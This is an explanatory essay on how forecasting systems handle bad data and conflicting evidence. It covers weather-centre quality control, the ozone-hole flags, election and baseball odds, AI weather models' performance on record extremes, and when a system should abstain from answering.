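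Philip Dawid in 1973 and Anthony O'Hagan in 1979 worked out conditions under which a model increasingly ignores one source of information as the conflict between sources grows. O'Hagan and Pericchi (2012), in *Bayesian heavy-tailed models and conflict resolution*, review the theory that followed and conclude that it does not come close to covering the complicated models that statisticians routinely use. In a large model, it may be hard to tell in advance which source the model will ignore.

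In the simple case, the modeller decides this beforehand by choosing the tails. Fúquene, Cook and Pericchi point out that people may know a lot about where a quantity lies and how much it varies, but very little about the tails, which are crucial when the prior and the data conflict. They recommend heavy-tailed priors for clinical trials, so that new results can override irrelevant earlier ones. That seems sensible for a carefully run trial, but less so for an automated data feed with frequent errors.

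A heavy-tailed error model for the sequencing data could have improved the 73% estimate of Omicron's share by pulling it towards the lower figure that total case numbers implied. The same kind of model, applied to American unemployment claims in March 2020, could have pulled the correct count towards the previous week's much lower one.

### How much bad data an estimate can survive

When an estimate uses many observations, the majority can limit the effect of a few bad ones. Statisticians measure this protection by the breakdown point, the smallest fraction of the data whose replacement can move the estimate arbitrarily far. Davies and Gather (2005), in *Breakdown and groups*, give it as 1/n for the mean of n observations, because one sufficiently extreme value can move the mean anywhere. For the median it is about 1/2.

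Davies and Gather illustrate the limit with the numbers 1.3, 1.5 and 1.8, plus the same three numbers shifted by a large amount. If the shift is 100, the shifted numbers are 101.3, 101.5 and 101.8. The median of all six is 51.55, halfway between 1.8 and 101.3. Like the 10 in the earlier example, it is far from every piece of evidence.

No method can survive 50% bad data if it treats all positions on the scale alike, so that adding 5 to every observation adds 5 to the estimate. Oja (2005) gives a short argument for this in *Discussion of "Breakdown and groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather*. It uses two altered copies of a dataset with an even number of observations. One copy has c added to the first half of the observations, and the other has c subtracted from the second half. Every value in the first copy is then c higher than in the second, so the two estimates must differ by c. But each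 copy still contains half of the original data, so a method that could survive 50% bad data would have to keep both estimates near the original one, which is impossible if c is large enough.

If more than half of the data have shifted together, the correct observations look like outliers. A median then follows the shifted majority, and a filter that removes outliers discards the correct observations. *Robust machine learning by median-of-means* (2017) gives the common-sense rule that nobody can learn from the good data when most of the data are bad.

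This is a worst case. If the bad values are scattered instead of shifted together, a small correct minority can stand out. Davies and Gather give the example of a few points that lie almost exactly on a line while 99% of the data are noise. Selective sequencing is closer to the worst case because it moves the apparent share in one direction, so the CDC's trimmed weights did little to correct it.

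Davies and Gather note that statisticians who know the possible range of the answer can raise the breakdown point to 1 by capping the estimate, because no data can then push it to infinity. But Oja points out that a "stupid" estimate that always gives the same number also has a breakdown point of 1, as would the hospital's "12%". Oja also considers a stricter definition, under which an estimate breaks down once bad data push it to the edge of its permitted range. By that definition, a single bad observation is enough to break one of Davies and Gather's capped estimates, which then stays within its range but no longer reflects the good data.

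### The storms of December 1999

Weather centres have to settle conflicts between a prior and new data several times a day. They compare new observations with a forecast made a few hours earlier, then combine the two into an "analysis", an estimate of the current state of the atmosphere from which the next forecast starts. For years, ECMWF discarded observations that were too far from the earlier forecast before combining them. Tavolato and Isaksen put the limit for surface pressure at about 4 hectopascals (hPa), though the earlier *Huber norm quality control in the IFS* (Tavolato and Isaksen, 2010) gives about 6 hPa. Average pressure at sea level is about 1,013 hPa.

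This usually works, because short forecasts are rarely so far off. In December 1999, two small, violent storms hit Europe, Lothar on the 26th and Martin on the 27th. France and Germany had dense networks of good weather stations, and readings from neighbouring stations were consistent. But in ERA-Interim, ECMWF's later reconstruction of past weather, the filter rejected most of the pressure readings near the centre of Martin, including the lowest, 963.5 hPa. Meteorologists who analysed the data by hand found that all the French readings were correct. ECMWF's original analysis used the same type of quality control, and it also made the storm too weak and put it in the wrong place.

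Other centres had the same problem. *An adaptive buddy check for observational quality control* (Dee, Rukhovets and colleagues, 2000) reports that Météo-France's medium-range forecasts of the storms were reasonably good. But its short-range forecast had become very poor by the time Martin reached the coast, and a simple filter then rejected many crucial readings because they disagreed with that forecast. Such a filter is most likely to reject correct readings when the forecast is least accurate and most needs them.

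Dee and colleagues changed NASA's system so that it relied more on neighbouring readings. The system flagged every reading more than two standard deviations from the forecast, then used the unflagged neighbours to predict each flagged reading. It accepted the reading if it was close enough to that prediction. The new part was a tolerance that depended on current conditions. If the unflagged readings were typically twice as far from the forecast as usual, the tolerance doubled.

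NASA's analysis put the lowest pressure in Martin at 978.8 hPa with fixed tolerances and 973.6 with adaptive ones, although the three lowest readings averaged 968.8. With adaptive tolerances, the system still rejected a ship's report of 879.8 hPa, which was clearly false. It also rejected seven ship reports and one coastal reading that were probably accurate, because it treated all readings from a six-hour period as simultaneous while the storm was moving fast. If every reading in an area fails the initial check, the system rejects them all because no unflagged neighbours remain. Dee and colleagues warn that this can happen when only a few isolated stations observe an extreme event.

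ECMWF replaced its old error model, which assumed that a reading either had a normally distributed error or was worthless. Under that model, a reading's weight dropped sharply from full to almost zero as its distance from the forecast increased. After excluding stations with persistent faults, Tavolato and Isaksen found very little evidence of worthless readings in 18 months of data. Readings far from the forecast were rare, but they were much more common than a normal distribution would produce, and most seemed to contain useful information.

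ECMWF therefore switched in September 2009 to the Huber norm, an error model that is normal in the middle and has exponential tails. If x is the distance from the forecast in standard deviations, the penalty is x² up to a transition point c, and 2c|x| − c² beyond it. The pull of an observation stops growing at c but never disappears. If the measurement of 20 in the earlier example had this kind of error, with c = 1, it would move the answer only from 0 to 1. Huber (1984) proved in *Finite Sample Breakdown of M- and P-Estimators* that estimators that limit the pull of each observation in this way have a breakdown point of 1/2, the same as the median.

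A reading x standard deviations from the forecast has (2c|x| − c²)/x² of the weight it would have under a purely normal model. With c = 1, that is 36% at five standard deviations and 13% at 15. Because a single outlying reading could now distort the analysis less, ECMWF relaxed its rejection limit from about five standard deviations to about 15. If several outlying readings agree, they pull the analysis towards them, which reduces their distance from it and increases their weights.

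When Tavolato and Isaksen reran Martin with the new method, every station's weight was at least 16%, and the centre of the storm moved west to the position indicated by the readings. The improvement for Lothar was much smaller. The lowest observed pressure was 962.4 hPa, while ERA-Interim had 978.0 and the rerun had 976.9. Increasing the model's resolution lowered the rerun's figure to 974.3. Quality control had discarded correct readings in both storms, but for Lothar this explains only a small part of the error.

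In a three-month test on 2008 data, the change improved forecasts slightly in the northern hemisphere and made no clear difference in the southern. The benefit came mostly from unusual cases. In June 2008, for example, ECMWF's five-day forecast for Europe failed badly after the old filter rejected balloon and aircraft readings over North America, most of them only just outside the limits. The forecast was much better with the new method.

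But the relaxed limits also let in bad data. One remote Antarctic station reported pressures with an almost constant error of 18 hPa, probably because its recorded altitude was wrong. In a test run for December 1999, a few of its hourly readings fell just inside the new limits. Each had little weight, but together they pulled the analysis towards the wrong value, which made the next readings look less strange. After a few rounds, the short forecast had moved about 8 hPa. A program for correcting biased stations then removed the rest of the disagreement, leaving an area of low pressure that was 9 hPa too deep. Tavolato and Isaksen fixed this by letting the program correct larger biases. They had noticed the problem only because they could compare the test run with another analysis.

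The German weather service had similar trouble with false readings from single buoys. Schraff (2013) reports that a stricter check greatly reduced the resulting errors, but might reject data in a case such as the storm of 26 December 1999.

### NASA's low ozone readings

The best-known story of a filter rejecting correct data is about the Antarctic ozone hole. In May 1985, Joseph Farman and colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone over their Halley Bay station had fallen sharply. NASA had been measuring ozone from a satellite since 1978 but had not announced a similar drop. According to the popular account, its software had thrown out the low values as errors, and NASA discovered them only after reading Farman's paper.

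The software had a limit, which Bhartia and McPeters (2018), who were members of the NASA team, describe in *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole*. It calculated total ozone using 21 standard profiles of the atmosphere, which covered totals from 200 to 650 Dobson units (DU). It could not reliably process values far outside this range, so it flagged anything below 180 DU as possibly wrong. Nobody had reliably measured a total below 180 DU before 1983.

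However, the software did not delete the flagged values. In a letter printed in IMS Bulletin's *Robustness of Statistical Gossip and the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (1990), McPeters explains that the team noticed a sudden increase in flags in the middle of 1984, when it processed the data for October 1983. It compared the satellite values with the only ground measurements it had, from the South Pole, which showed a normal 300 DU. Those measurements were wrong because they had been made at the wrong wavelengths.

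According to Bhartia and McPeters, new data from the South Pole agreed with the satellite data in October 1984. In December, the team submitted a summary of its findings for a conference the following August. Farman's paper came out between the submission and the conference.

Farman remembered this differently. He said the software had flagged about 70% of the October data but nobody was looking, according to an interview quoted in a reader's comment on *What did NASA know? and when did they know it?* (2017), an article by the climate scientist Gavin Schmidt. The December 1984 summary, which Schmidt reproduces, shows that the team knew about the low values months before Farman published. The claim that it noticed them as early as the summer rests on its members' recollections. Farman also said NASA knew by about January 1985, so the two accounts disagree less than they seem.

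Schmidt blames poor communication more than the algorithm. Farman's colleague Jonathan Shanklin wrote to NASA in October 1983 to ask whether satellite data confirmed the low readings. The letter went to a centre that did not handle the satellite, and NASA had not yet processed the data anyway. The British measurements, which could have settled the matter, were not in the international archive that the NASA team used.

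Still, the limit contributed to the delay because it made real values look like a fault, and the team then needed outside evidence to accept them. To produce its first maps, the team had to extrapolate the standard profiles below 200 DU. The resulting values were somewhat inaccurate, but the maps showed the hole in the right place. The ozone really was that low, but the software could not measure such low values properly, so the flags were justified in one sense.

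The limit also could not reveal the earlier decline. In the satellite figures that Bowman (1986) later published, average October ozone over Halley Bay fell from 275 DU in 1979 to 221 DU in 1982. Every average in those years was above 180 DU, so a check for impossible values would have passed them all.

### Errors and real surprises

Moving a limit changes how many errors get through and how many correct but unusual values the filter removes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a weather centre receives 1,000 badly wrong readings every month. In a quiet month, 10 correct readings are equally far from the forecast, and in a month with a great storm, 500 are. If the filter rejects every reading that far from the forecast, about 99% of its rejections are right in a quiet month but only 67% in the stormy one. Over a year with one such storm, the figure is still about 95%, which looks excellent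 even though most of the filter's mistakes came from the storm.

Dee and colleagues explain that statisticians can find the best limit only if they know how both good and bad observations are distributed. Past data can show how often instruments fail, but not how far good observations of a new kind of storm or virus will be from the forecast.

A weather centre can set different limits for different instruments. ECMWF relaxed its limits even further for the probes that aircraft drop into tropical cyclones, because these are accurate and measure the conditions that forecasts get wrong. It kept strict limits for satellite data, which clouds and rain often contaminate. This works because the centre has long experience with each instrument. An agency that tracks a new variant has much less experience to rely on, since the way laboratories choose their samples can change within weeks.

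Agreement between observations is usually better evidence of whether they are right than their distance from the forecast, unless they share the same error. The Antarctic station's hourly readings agreed with each other because they all had the same bias. If health departments across the US were sequencing probable Omicron samples first in December 2021, data from different states would have agreed for the same reason. A filter that compared the states might then have accepted the sequences behind the 73% estimate.

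## Elections, sport and weather: failures in well-understood systems

Omicron, the 2009 flu pandemic and the surge in gold imports were all new situations for the models. But Mowshowitz's experience suggested that novelty isn't the whole problem, because models also struggle where the rules are known and the records go back decades. In *What's up with the CDC nowcast?* he mentioned that he had watched other people struggle with well-understood situations too.

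Some of his experience probably came from professional sports betting, which he later described to McKenzie in *Bet on it*. One of his specialities was working out the odds that a bookmaker's other odds imply. Suppose bookmakers expect 42.5 points in an American football game and a home win by 6.5. The home team should then score about 24.5 points and the visitors about 18. A bookmaker whose other odds assume 20 points for the home team has made a mistake, even though 20 is an ordinary score.

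Mowshowitz also told McKenzie that a bettor's great advantage is the option to do nothing. A bettor can look at 100 markets, skip 97 and make money on the other three. A forecaster who has to publish a number for every state, pitch or square of a weather map does not have that option.

### How an election forecast links the states

Americans elect their president state by state, and in most states the winner takes all the electoral votes. A forecaster therefore needs to know which combinations of states a candidate is likely to win. *Grappling with uncertainty in forecasting the 2024 U.S. presidential election* (2024) describes the model that the statistician Andrew Gelman, Merlin Heidemanns and Elliott Morris built for *The Economist* in 2020. The model combined national polls, state polls and "fundamentals", such as the state of the economy, and allowed for correlation among the states.

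In a very simple version of such a model, the computer draws one national error, N, and a separate error, eᵢ, for each state:

result in state i = forecast for state i + N + eᵢ

The model then adds up the electoral votes and repeats the process thousands of times. A candidate who wins 70% of the simulations has a 70% chance of winning. If N has a standard deviation of 3 points and each eᵢ has one of 2, the correlation between any two states is 3²/(3² + 2²), or about 0.69. Real models add errors that only similar states share, so Wisconsin moves more closely with Michigan than with Hawaii.

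Correlation between state errors greatly affects the national forecast. Suppose there are 50 states of equal size, each with an error of 4 points. If the errors are independent, they mostly cancel out, leaving a national error of only 0.6 points. With a correlation of 0.7, the national error is 3.4 points. A forecaster who ignored the correlation would be far too sure that a candidate with a two-point lead would win. Chernov, Elenev and Song (2024) found that two common factors drove the vast majority of the variation in state voter preferences in 2024, and they warn that ignoring correlations can bias the estimated odds of winning.

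### Sensible odds for each state, strange odds for pairs

In October 2020, a reader pointed Gelman to a file of 40,000 simulations of the contest between Donald Trump and Joe Biden, posted by FiveThirtyEight, the forecasting site that Nate Silver then led. The odds for individual states looked about right. For example, Trump had a 13% chance of winning Pennsylvania and a 1% chance of winning New Jersey.

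In *Reverse-engineering the problematic tail behavior of the Fivethirtyeight presidential election forecast*, Gelman (2020) looked at what the forecast predicted for one state when Trump won or lost another.

| First state | Second state | Trump's chance in the second if he lost the first | If he won the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin | Pennsylvania | 6% | 61% |
| New Jersey | Pennsylvania | 13% | 39% |
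| New Jersey | Alaska | 80% | 58% |
| Washington | Mississippi | 90% | 31% |

The first row makes sense, but the last two are very odd. A Republican victory in New Jersey would have been an enormous upset, and it would probably have meant that the polls were wrong across the country or that millions of voters had changed their minds. Either would have helped Trump in Alaska too, but in the simulations he was less likely to win Alaska if he won New Jersey.

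Adam Pearce found 242 pairs of states with negative correlations. According to FlowingData's *Comparing correlation in the FiveThirtyEight and Economist election forecasts* (2020), FiveThirtyEight's model differed most clearly from *The Economist*'s in the correlations between very Democratic places, such as California and Vermont, and very Republican ones, such as Kentucky and Mississippi.

None of this was visible in the headline odds. Trump won New Jersey in only about 1% of the simulations. If he had also won Alaska in all of those, instead of 58% of them, his overall chance in Alaska would have risen by about 0.4 percentage points. An editor who checked each state's odds separately would have found little to object to. Checking combinations is much more work, because 50 states and Washington, DC, make 1,275 pairs and more than 20,000 groups of three.

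Gelman first suspected that FiveThirtyEight had given each state its own heavy-tailed error. A simulated Trump win in New Jersey would then most likely come from a freak result in that state alone. That would explain why his chances in Pennsylvania were only slightly higher in simulations where he won New Jersey, but not why his chances in Alaska were lower.

Gelman blamed this on correlations that were too low or even negative, and guessed that FiveThirtyEight had calculated them from the characteristics of the states. The forecast was uncertain mainly because the polls might be wrong or opinion might shift late in the campaign, and a large error of either kind would probably move Washington and Mississippi in the same direction, even though the two states are very different.

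Low correlations can also make the odds for individual states too wide. Suppose a forecaster wants a national error of 3 points in the example with 50 equal states. With a correlation of 0.8, the error in each state must be about 3.3 points. With a correlation of 0.3, it must be about 5.4, because more of the state errors cancel out. If the errors follow a bell curve, a candidate who is 15 points behind in a state wins it about once in 400 simulations with the lower correlation, and less than once in 200,000 with the higher one. Gelman thought something like this explained why Biden had a 2% chance in Alabama.

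Silver had defended wide tails as deliberately conservative. He also replied that FiveThirtyEight had based its correlations on detailed data, and that the problems Gelman's side raised were "more debatable than wrong". The 2016 election gave his position some support. According to *Polling averages and political forecasts*, a 2024 post on Gelman's blog, critics attacked FiveThirtyEight for giving Hillary Clinton only a two-thirds chance of winning, and she lost.

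Another defence, from a reader of Gelman's blog, was that if a candidate wins a state where victory seemed almost impossible, the cause may be peculiar to that state, because no plausible national swing would be large enough. This is a reasonable argument for a weak correlation between states in extreme cases, but not for a negative one. A forecaster can also produce wide tails without negative correlations, by giving the shared national error heavy tails. Gelman acknowledged that this change would be awkward in the middle of a campaign, because FiveThirtyEight would have had to reduce the errors for individual states to compensate and then check everything again.

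### Biden's odds after the 2024 debate

By 2024, Silver had left FiveThirtyEight and taken his models with him, and the site had hired Morris to build a new one. On 27 June, Biden performed badly in a debate with Trump. Over the next few weeks, FiveThirtyEight's polling average moved two points towards Trump, but the new model's estimate of Biden's chance of winning went up, as Silver complained in a passage quoted in FlowingData's *Nate Silver critiques the new 538 forecast model* (2024).

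FiveThirtyEight, quoted by MishTalk, explained that Biden trailed by about 2 points in its estimate from polls, but its fundamentals implied that he would win by about 2.5. Giving both equal weight would put him ahead by a quarter of a point. In Semafor's *The only place Biden is winning*, a source at ABC News, which owned FiveThirtyEight, said the fundamentals included economic growth, the president's approval rating and whether an incumbent was running. Polls in July can change a lot by November, so it was reasonable for the model not to follow them closely.

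Silver thought the forecast amounted to saying that Biden would probably win because he was the incumbent, and he thought the model might have a bug. He also objected to the forecast's wide range, which in Pennsylvania ran from Biden winning by 18 points to Trump winning by 17. In *Why I don't buy 538's new election model*, he admitted that he sold a competing forecast and was "not a fan" of Morris.

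In *My comments on Nate Silver’s comments on the Fivethirtyeight election forecast* (2024), Gelman noted with amusement that Silver was now making the complaint others had made about Silver's own model in 2020. He also pointed out that part of the disagreement was about how much public opinion might change during the campaign. Swings had been small in recent elections, but a forecaster could reasonably doubt that they would stay small.

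Silver's criticism of the forecast's direction seems stronger than his criticism of its width. A low weight on polls explains why bad polls hardly hurt Biden, but not why his odds improved. The improvement required some other good news for him, which probably seemed implausible to the many readers who had just watched the debate.

Silver's own model at least moved in the right direction, lowering Biden's chance of winning from 35% to 28%. Silver still thought this was too optimistic, because Biden no longer seemed capable of running the kind of campaign he needed for a comeback. He compared relying on the model to betting on a basketball team without adjusting for the loss of an important player five minutes into the game. Biden withdrew on 21 July, so no election tested either forecast.

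### Baseball odds that moved the wrong way

Baseball should be easier to model than an election, because the rules hardly change and teams play thousands of games a year. Each batter faces a series of pitches. A pitch outside the target area that the batter does not swing at is a "ball". After four balls the batter walks to first base, and after three strikes the batter is out. The count is the number of balls and strikes so far.

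The simplest way to produce live odds that a batter will reach base is to look up how often batters have done so from the same count. In the first week or so of the 2022 season, batters reached base 31.3% of the time overall, 25.9% after one strike and 18.5% after two. A more complex model also includes the batter, the pitcher and the ballpark. It has to learn from past games how much each of these matters, and with many inputs it can easily fit coincidences instead of real patterns.

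Apple TV+ showed live odds from a company called nVenue on its baseball broadcasts that year. Legal Sports Report's *Micro-Betting Startup Questioned On ‘Clearly Inaccurate’ MLB Odds* reports that the odds were based on about 110 inputs and that nVenue also hoped to sell them for bets on individual moments in a game.

Ben Clemens tested the probabilities shown on Apple TV+ baseball broadcasts in *How Good Are Those Probabilities on the Apple TV+ Broadcasts?*, published by FanGraphs. With the help of podcast listeners, he recorded the odds from 12 games. He compared 2,075 of them with the predictions of a model that used only the count of balls and strikes and ignored who was batting. Clemens called this model "terrible", but its predictions were more accurate than the broadcast odds.

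Clemens measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not). Lower scores are better. The score was 0.226 for nVenue and 0.218 for the count-only model, which did better in eight games and worse in three. He also used each model to bet against the other's odds. The bets based on the count-only model won 134.8 units, while those based on nVenue's lost 11.

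Anyone who knew baseball could see that some of the odds moved the wrong way, rising after a strike or falling after a ball. Marcus Semien of the Texas Rangers began one turn at bat with a 22% chance of reaching base. His chance rose to 31% after one strike and 32% after a second, then fell to 18% after two balls. Clemens counted 216 such "wrong-way" moves, about one prediction in ten. As with Biden's odds in July 2024, each number was believable alone, but the change was absurd. The baseball case is clearer because hardly anything except the count had changed between pitches.

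nVenue replied that averages cannot tell the whole story, and that its own studies, based on far more data, had found its predictions more accurate than an average. Clemens's sample was small, and several predictions often came from the same turn at bat. But the count-only model also won when he looked only at predictions made before the first pitch, when it simply gave the league average.

Clemens repeated the test on 12 games in 2023, in FanGraphs' *Let’s Check In on the Odds on Apple TV+’s Friday Night Baseball*, and found that wrong-way moves had fallen to 28 out of 2,368 predictions. He suspected that nVenue had added a check, such as repeating the previous number whenever the new one would move the wrong way. The odds at the start of each turn at bat also varied much less. In 2022, 37% of the opening chances of reaching base were below 26% or above 36%. In 2023, more than half were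 between 31% and 33%, close to the league average of 32%.

This made the odds more accurate, but only slightly better than the count-only model's, with a Brier score of 0.198 compared with 0.200. nVenue had removed most of the absurd predictions largely by moving its odds towards an average rate, like the hospital's "12%".

### Home advantage without a crowd

A sports model can also fail because something it correctly learned stops being true. Teams win more often at home, and a model that ignored this would do badly. In the 1985–86 American professional basketball season, always picking the home team was right 66% of the time, compared with 71% for bookmakers' predictions.

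Forecasters often treat this advantage as a constant, h, in the log-odds of a home win:

log-odds of a home win = home team's strength − visitors' strength + h

When many sports resumed without spectators in 2020, home advantage shrank in several European football leagues, though by very different amounts. A model fitted to earlier seasons still added the old home advantage, h. In a sport without draws, if two teams are equally strong and h falls from 0.4 to 0.2, the home team's true chance of winning falls from 60% to 55%, but the model still gives 60%.

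A 60% chance of a home win looks plausible, so the error shows up only over many games. It takes nearly 400 to distinguish a 55% home record from a 60% one with reasonable confidence. Major League Baseball normally plays that many in about a month, while the National Football League takes more than a season. Forecasters could see that the stands were empty and guess that h should be lower. But they had little experience of whole seasons without crowds, so they had to choose between a constant they knew was doubtful and a new one based on hardly any data.

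### Storms stronger than any in the training data

Weather forecasters understand their system better than almost any other professional forecasters. Traditional models solve physical equations for the movement of air, heat and moisture. In recent years, developers have also trained neural networks to predict the weather directly from past weather. These learned models need far less computing power to run and are now often more accurate on average, but average accuracy is a poor guide to how well they predict rare extremes.

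Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, tested this by training three versions of the model FourCastNet. They trained the first on weather from 1979 to 2015. For the second, they removed all data from times when there was a strong tropical cyclone, roughly category 3 or above, which was 25% of the data. For the third, they removed the same amount at random but kept all the strong storms, to check whether having less data mattered by itself.

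The models were tested on 20 category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023, whose central pressure fell below 970 hPa (lower pressure means a stronger storm). The two versions whose training data included strong storms did fairly well, though the storms they predicted were somewhat too weak. In forecasts from the version trained without strong storms, the pressure barely fell below 980 hPa. When a forecast began with a storm already stronger than any in its training data, this version predicted that the storm would weaken.

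For Hurricane Lee in 2023, the model forecast a category 3 storm instead of a category 5. A reader would have had no reason to reject that forecast. Standard tests would not have revealed the problem either, because all three versions of the model predicted ordinary weather and storm paths about equally well.

FourCastNet also produced physically impossible output. In a real cyclone, the wind around the centre has to match the pressure differences that hold the storm together. In forecasts from all versions, this balance failed within about 200 km of the centre. A few runs of the version without strong storms did reach 970 hPa, but only because the simulation had become unstable and was about to break down. A filter that removed unstable runs would have left only forecasts that were too mild.

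Forcing the model to satisfy the balance might not help much, because the version trained on all the storms violated it about as badly yet predicted their strength much better. Sun and colleagues concluded that the main problem was the lack of strong storms in the training data. When they removed strong storms in only one ocean basin from that data, the model could still forecast some of them there, apparently because it had learned from similar storms elsewhere.

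### Too mild, or too many false alarms?

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, studied real records instead of removing data. They counted an event as a record if it was more extreme than anything at that place in the same calendar month from 1979 to 2017. Their grid had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records in 2020, though a single heatwave could set records in many neighbouring squares.

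Three learned models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi, mostly did better than HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast, when all days were counted. But HRES did better on record-breaking weather at nearly every forecast length. The learned models' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which a record was broken, as if their forecasts were capped near the old extremes. Sebastian Engelke, one of the researchers who compared the models, said in a KIT statement (2026) that physics-based models "remain indispensable" for the most extreme events.

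But the comparison included only days when a record occurred, so it favoured models that predict records too often. Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, counted the false alarms as well, using forecasts for 2022. Their results for heat records were:

| Model | Records it missed | Record forecasts that were false alarms | Records forecast for each one observed |
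|---|---|---|---|
| HRES (physics-based) | 47% | 65% | 1.52 |
| GraphCast | 70% | 50% | 0.60 |
| Aurora | 73% | 29% | 0.38 |
| Pangu-Weather | 82% | 50% | 0.37 |

HRES generally came first when the score ignored false alarms, but it came last on longer-range forecasts when the score penalised false alarms more heavily than misses. After Biegert and colleagues corrected for the models' tendency to forecast too many or too few records, the models differed much less in how much information their forecasts contained. A city that would rather open cooling centres unnecessarily than miss a heatwave might still prefer HRES.

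The forecasts are mild partly because of how developers train these models. Suppose there is a 20% chance of 42°C tomorrow and an 80% chance of 36°C, and the local record is 40°C. A model trained to minimise its squared error should predict the average, 37.2°C, even if its estimate of the chance of a record is exactly right. HRES instead simulates one physically possible course of the weather, which may include the record.

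A fairer test accounts for each model's uncertainty by comparing ensembles, which are sets of forecasts that together represent the range of possible weather. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) compared ECMWF's physics-based ensemble with two learned ensembles, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen. In 2022, 39% to 45% of heat records were hotter than every forecast in the physics-based ensemble, depending on how far ahead it was forecasting. For the learned ensembles, the figure was 9% to 21%.

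Looking only at record days makes even a well-calibrated ensemble seem too cool, so these percentages exaggerate the problem. But the learned ensembles also did better on scores that include every day. In forecasts made three days ahead, records were 48% more common than the physics-based ensemble's probabilities implied, while WeatherNext 2's probabilities were almost exactly right. A standard statistical correction reduced the physics-based ensemble's misses to 9–16%, but it overcorrected, and records then occurred only 72% as often as forecast.

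This is strong evidence that learned models can forecast record heat, but it leaves open how well they forecast the strongest storms. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, studied 178 tropical cyclones. FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, predicted location better than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble for about 90% of the 41 storms they could compare in 2025. But FGN and GenCast, another learned model, tended to underestimate peak winds, and ECMWF's ensemble was closer.

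The results for heat and storms may differ because a local record is not always new to the model. A temperature that London has never had may be common in Madrid, and FourCastNet could learn about storms in one ocean from storms in another. It did worst on storms stronger than any tropical storm in its training data.

### What understanding the system buys

In all three fields, people understood the system well enough to recognise nonsense without waiting for the outcome. A baseball fan knows that a strike does not help the batter, and a meteorologist can check whether a storm's winds match its pressure. But somebody has to turn that knowledge into a test. nVenue used about a hundred inputs and still published odds that broke one of baseball's simplest patterns.

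Fast feedback and many repetitions matter at least as much. Clemens needed only 12 games to show that nVenue's odds were poor, and a weather centre can check its forecasts every day, but presidential elections happen every four years. Gelman, Hullman and colleagues warn in *Information, incentives, and goals in election forecasts* (2020) that incentives may influence how much uncertainty forecasters report, because it is so hard to check whether election forecasts are calibrated.

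A forecast's errors are correlated across states, so the 50 states do not provide 50 separate tests. After the 2020 election, Gelman and Morris (2020), in *Comparing election outcomes to our forecast and to the previous election*, found that their 95% intervals covered most of the state results, but they attributed this to luck. If Biden had done slightly better, all 50 results would have been inside the intervals, and if he had done slightly worse, many would have been outside. With a correlation of 0.7 between states, 50 results give about as much information about a model's average error as 1.4 independent results.

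Outside criticism can partly make up for this. In the summer of 2020, Silver complained that *The Economist*'s model made Biden too likely to win the popular vote. Gelman and his colleagues checked, agreed, and changed the model in August, three months before there was a result to compare it with.

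## When the system declines to answer

A forecasting system can decline to answer some questions if its owners allow it, just as a bettor can pass over 97 markets and bet on three. The owners then need a rule for when the system should answer, and that rule depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer.

### How sure is sure enough

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer costs k points, and declining to answer earns 0. If the system's best answer has a probability p of being right, the expected score for giving it is

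p − k(1 − p)

If a right answer scores 1 point, a wrong answer loses k points, and declining scores 0, then a system with probability p of being right scores p − k(1 − p) on average by answering. This is above 0 only if p is greater than k/(1 + k). When a wrong answer loses 1 point, the system should answer if its chance of being right is more than 50%. When a wrong answer loses 9 points, the threshold is 90%. When a wrong answer loses nothing, the threshold is zero and the system should always guess.

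Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described the best rule for deciding when to decline to answer in pattern recognition, where a program sorts inputs into categories. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* still starts from Chow's cost-based model. Researchers now often call a classifier that may abstain "selective".

The choice of k sets a point on the curve of errors against answer rate. In a made-up example, a system's chance of being right ranges evenly from 50% on the hardest cases to 100% on the easiest. The last column gives its score when k is 9.

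| Threshold | Answer rate | Share of answers that are wrong | Score per 100 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 25% | −150 |
| 75% | 50% | 12.5% | −12.5 |
| 90% | 20% | 5% | +10 |
| 99% | 2% | 0.5% | +1.9 |

The system gives up the most right answers per error when it removes the last few errors. Raising the threshold slightly above 90% discards answers that are right nine times out of ten, so the system loses nine right answers for each wrong one it avoids. Raising it slightly above 99% loses 99 right answers for each wrong one avoided.

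The table also shows how abstention can make a system look more accurate than it is. With a threshold of 90%, its published answers are right 95% of the time, but it would be right only 75% of the time if it had to answer everything. Someone who sees only the published record may overestimate how well it would do in a hard week.

Chow also showed that the error rate can be calculated from how often the system declines at each threshold. An agency could therefore estimate its error rate without checking any answers, if the probabilities are correct.

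### When the probabilities are wrong

Distribution shift can make those probabilities badly wrong. In the earlier example of a disease that causes coughing, about 6% of people who coughed had the disease when it was rare. A model fitted at that time would call a coughing patient healthy with 94% confidence, enough to pass a 90% threshold. Once 20% of the population has the disease, 60% of coughing patients have it, but the model still answers "healthy" with 94% confidence. Based on its probabilities, it should score about +0.4 points per patient, but it averages −5.

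The model would answer for all of these patients, even though it would be wrong about most of them. The threshold catches cases where the model's confidence is low, but a shift in the data can make the model wrong even where its confidence is high.

*Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors. It proposes a separate threshold for each category, which worked better on remote-sensing images. In the coughing example, a threshold of 95% for "healthy" would have stopped the mistakes, but it would also have stopped the model from clearing coughing patients in ordinary times, when 94% of them were healthy. Someone would have to know about the shift to choose the right threshold, and could then correct the probabilities directly.

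### Intervals from past errors

Conformal prediction measures a model's errors on data the model was not fitted to and uses them to build an interval around the next prediction, so it does not rely on the model's own probabilities.

Suppose a hospital has a program that predicts daily admissions. The staff fit it to last year's data but hold back nine days. On those nine days, its predictions are off by 2, 3, 5, 6, 8, 9, 11, 14 and 20 patients. If the program predicts 100 admissions for tomorrow, the 90% interval uses the largest error, 20, and runs from 80 to 120. The 80% interval uses the second largest, 14, and runs from 86 to 114.

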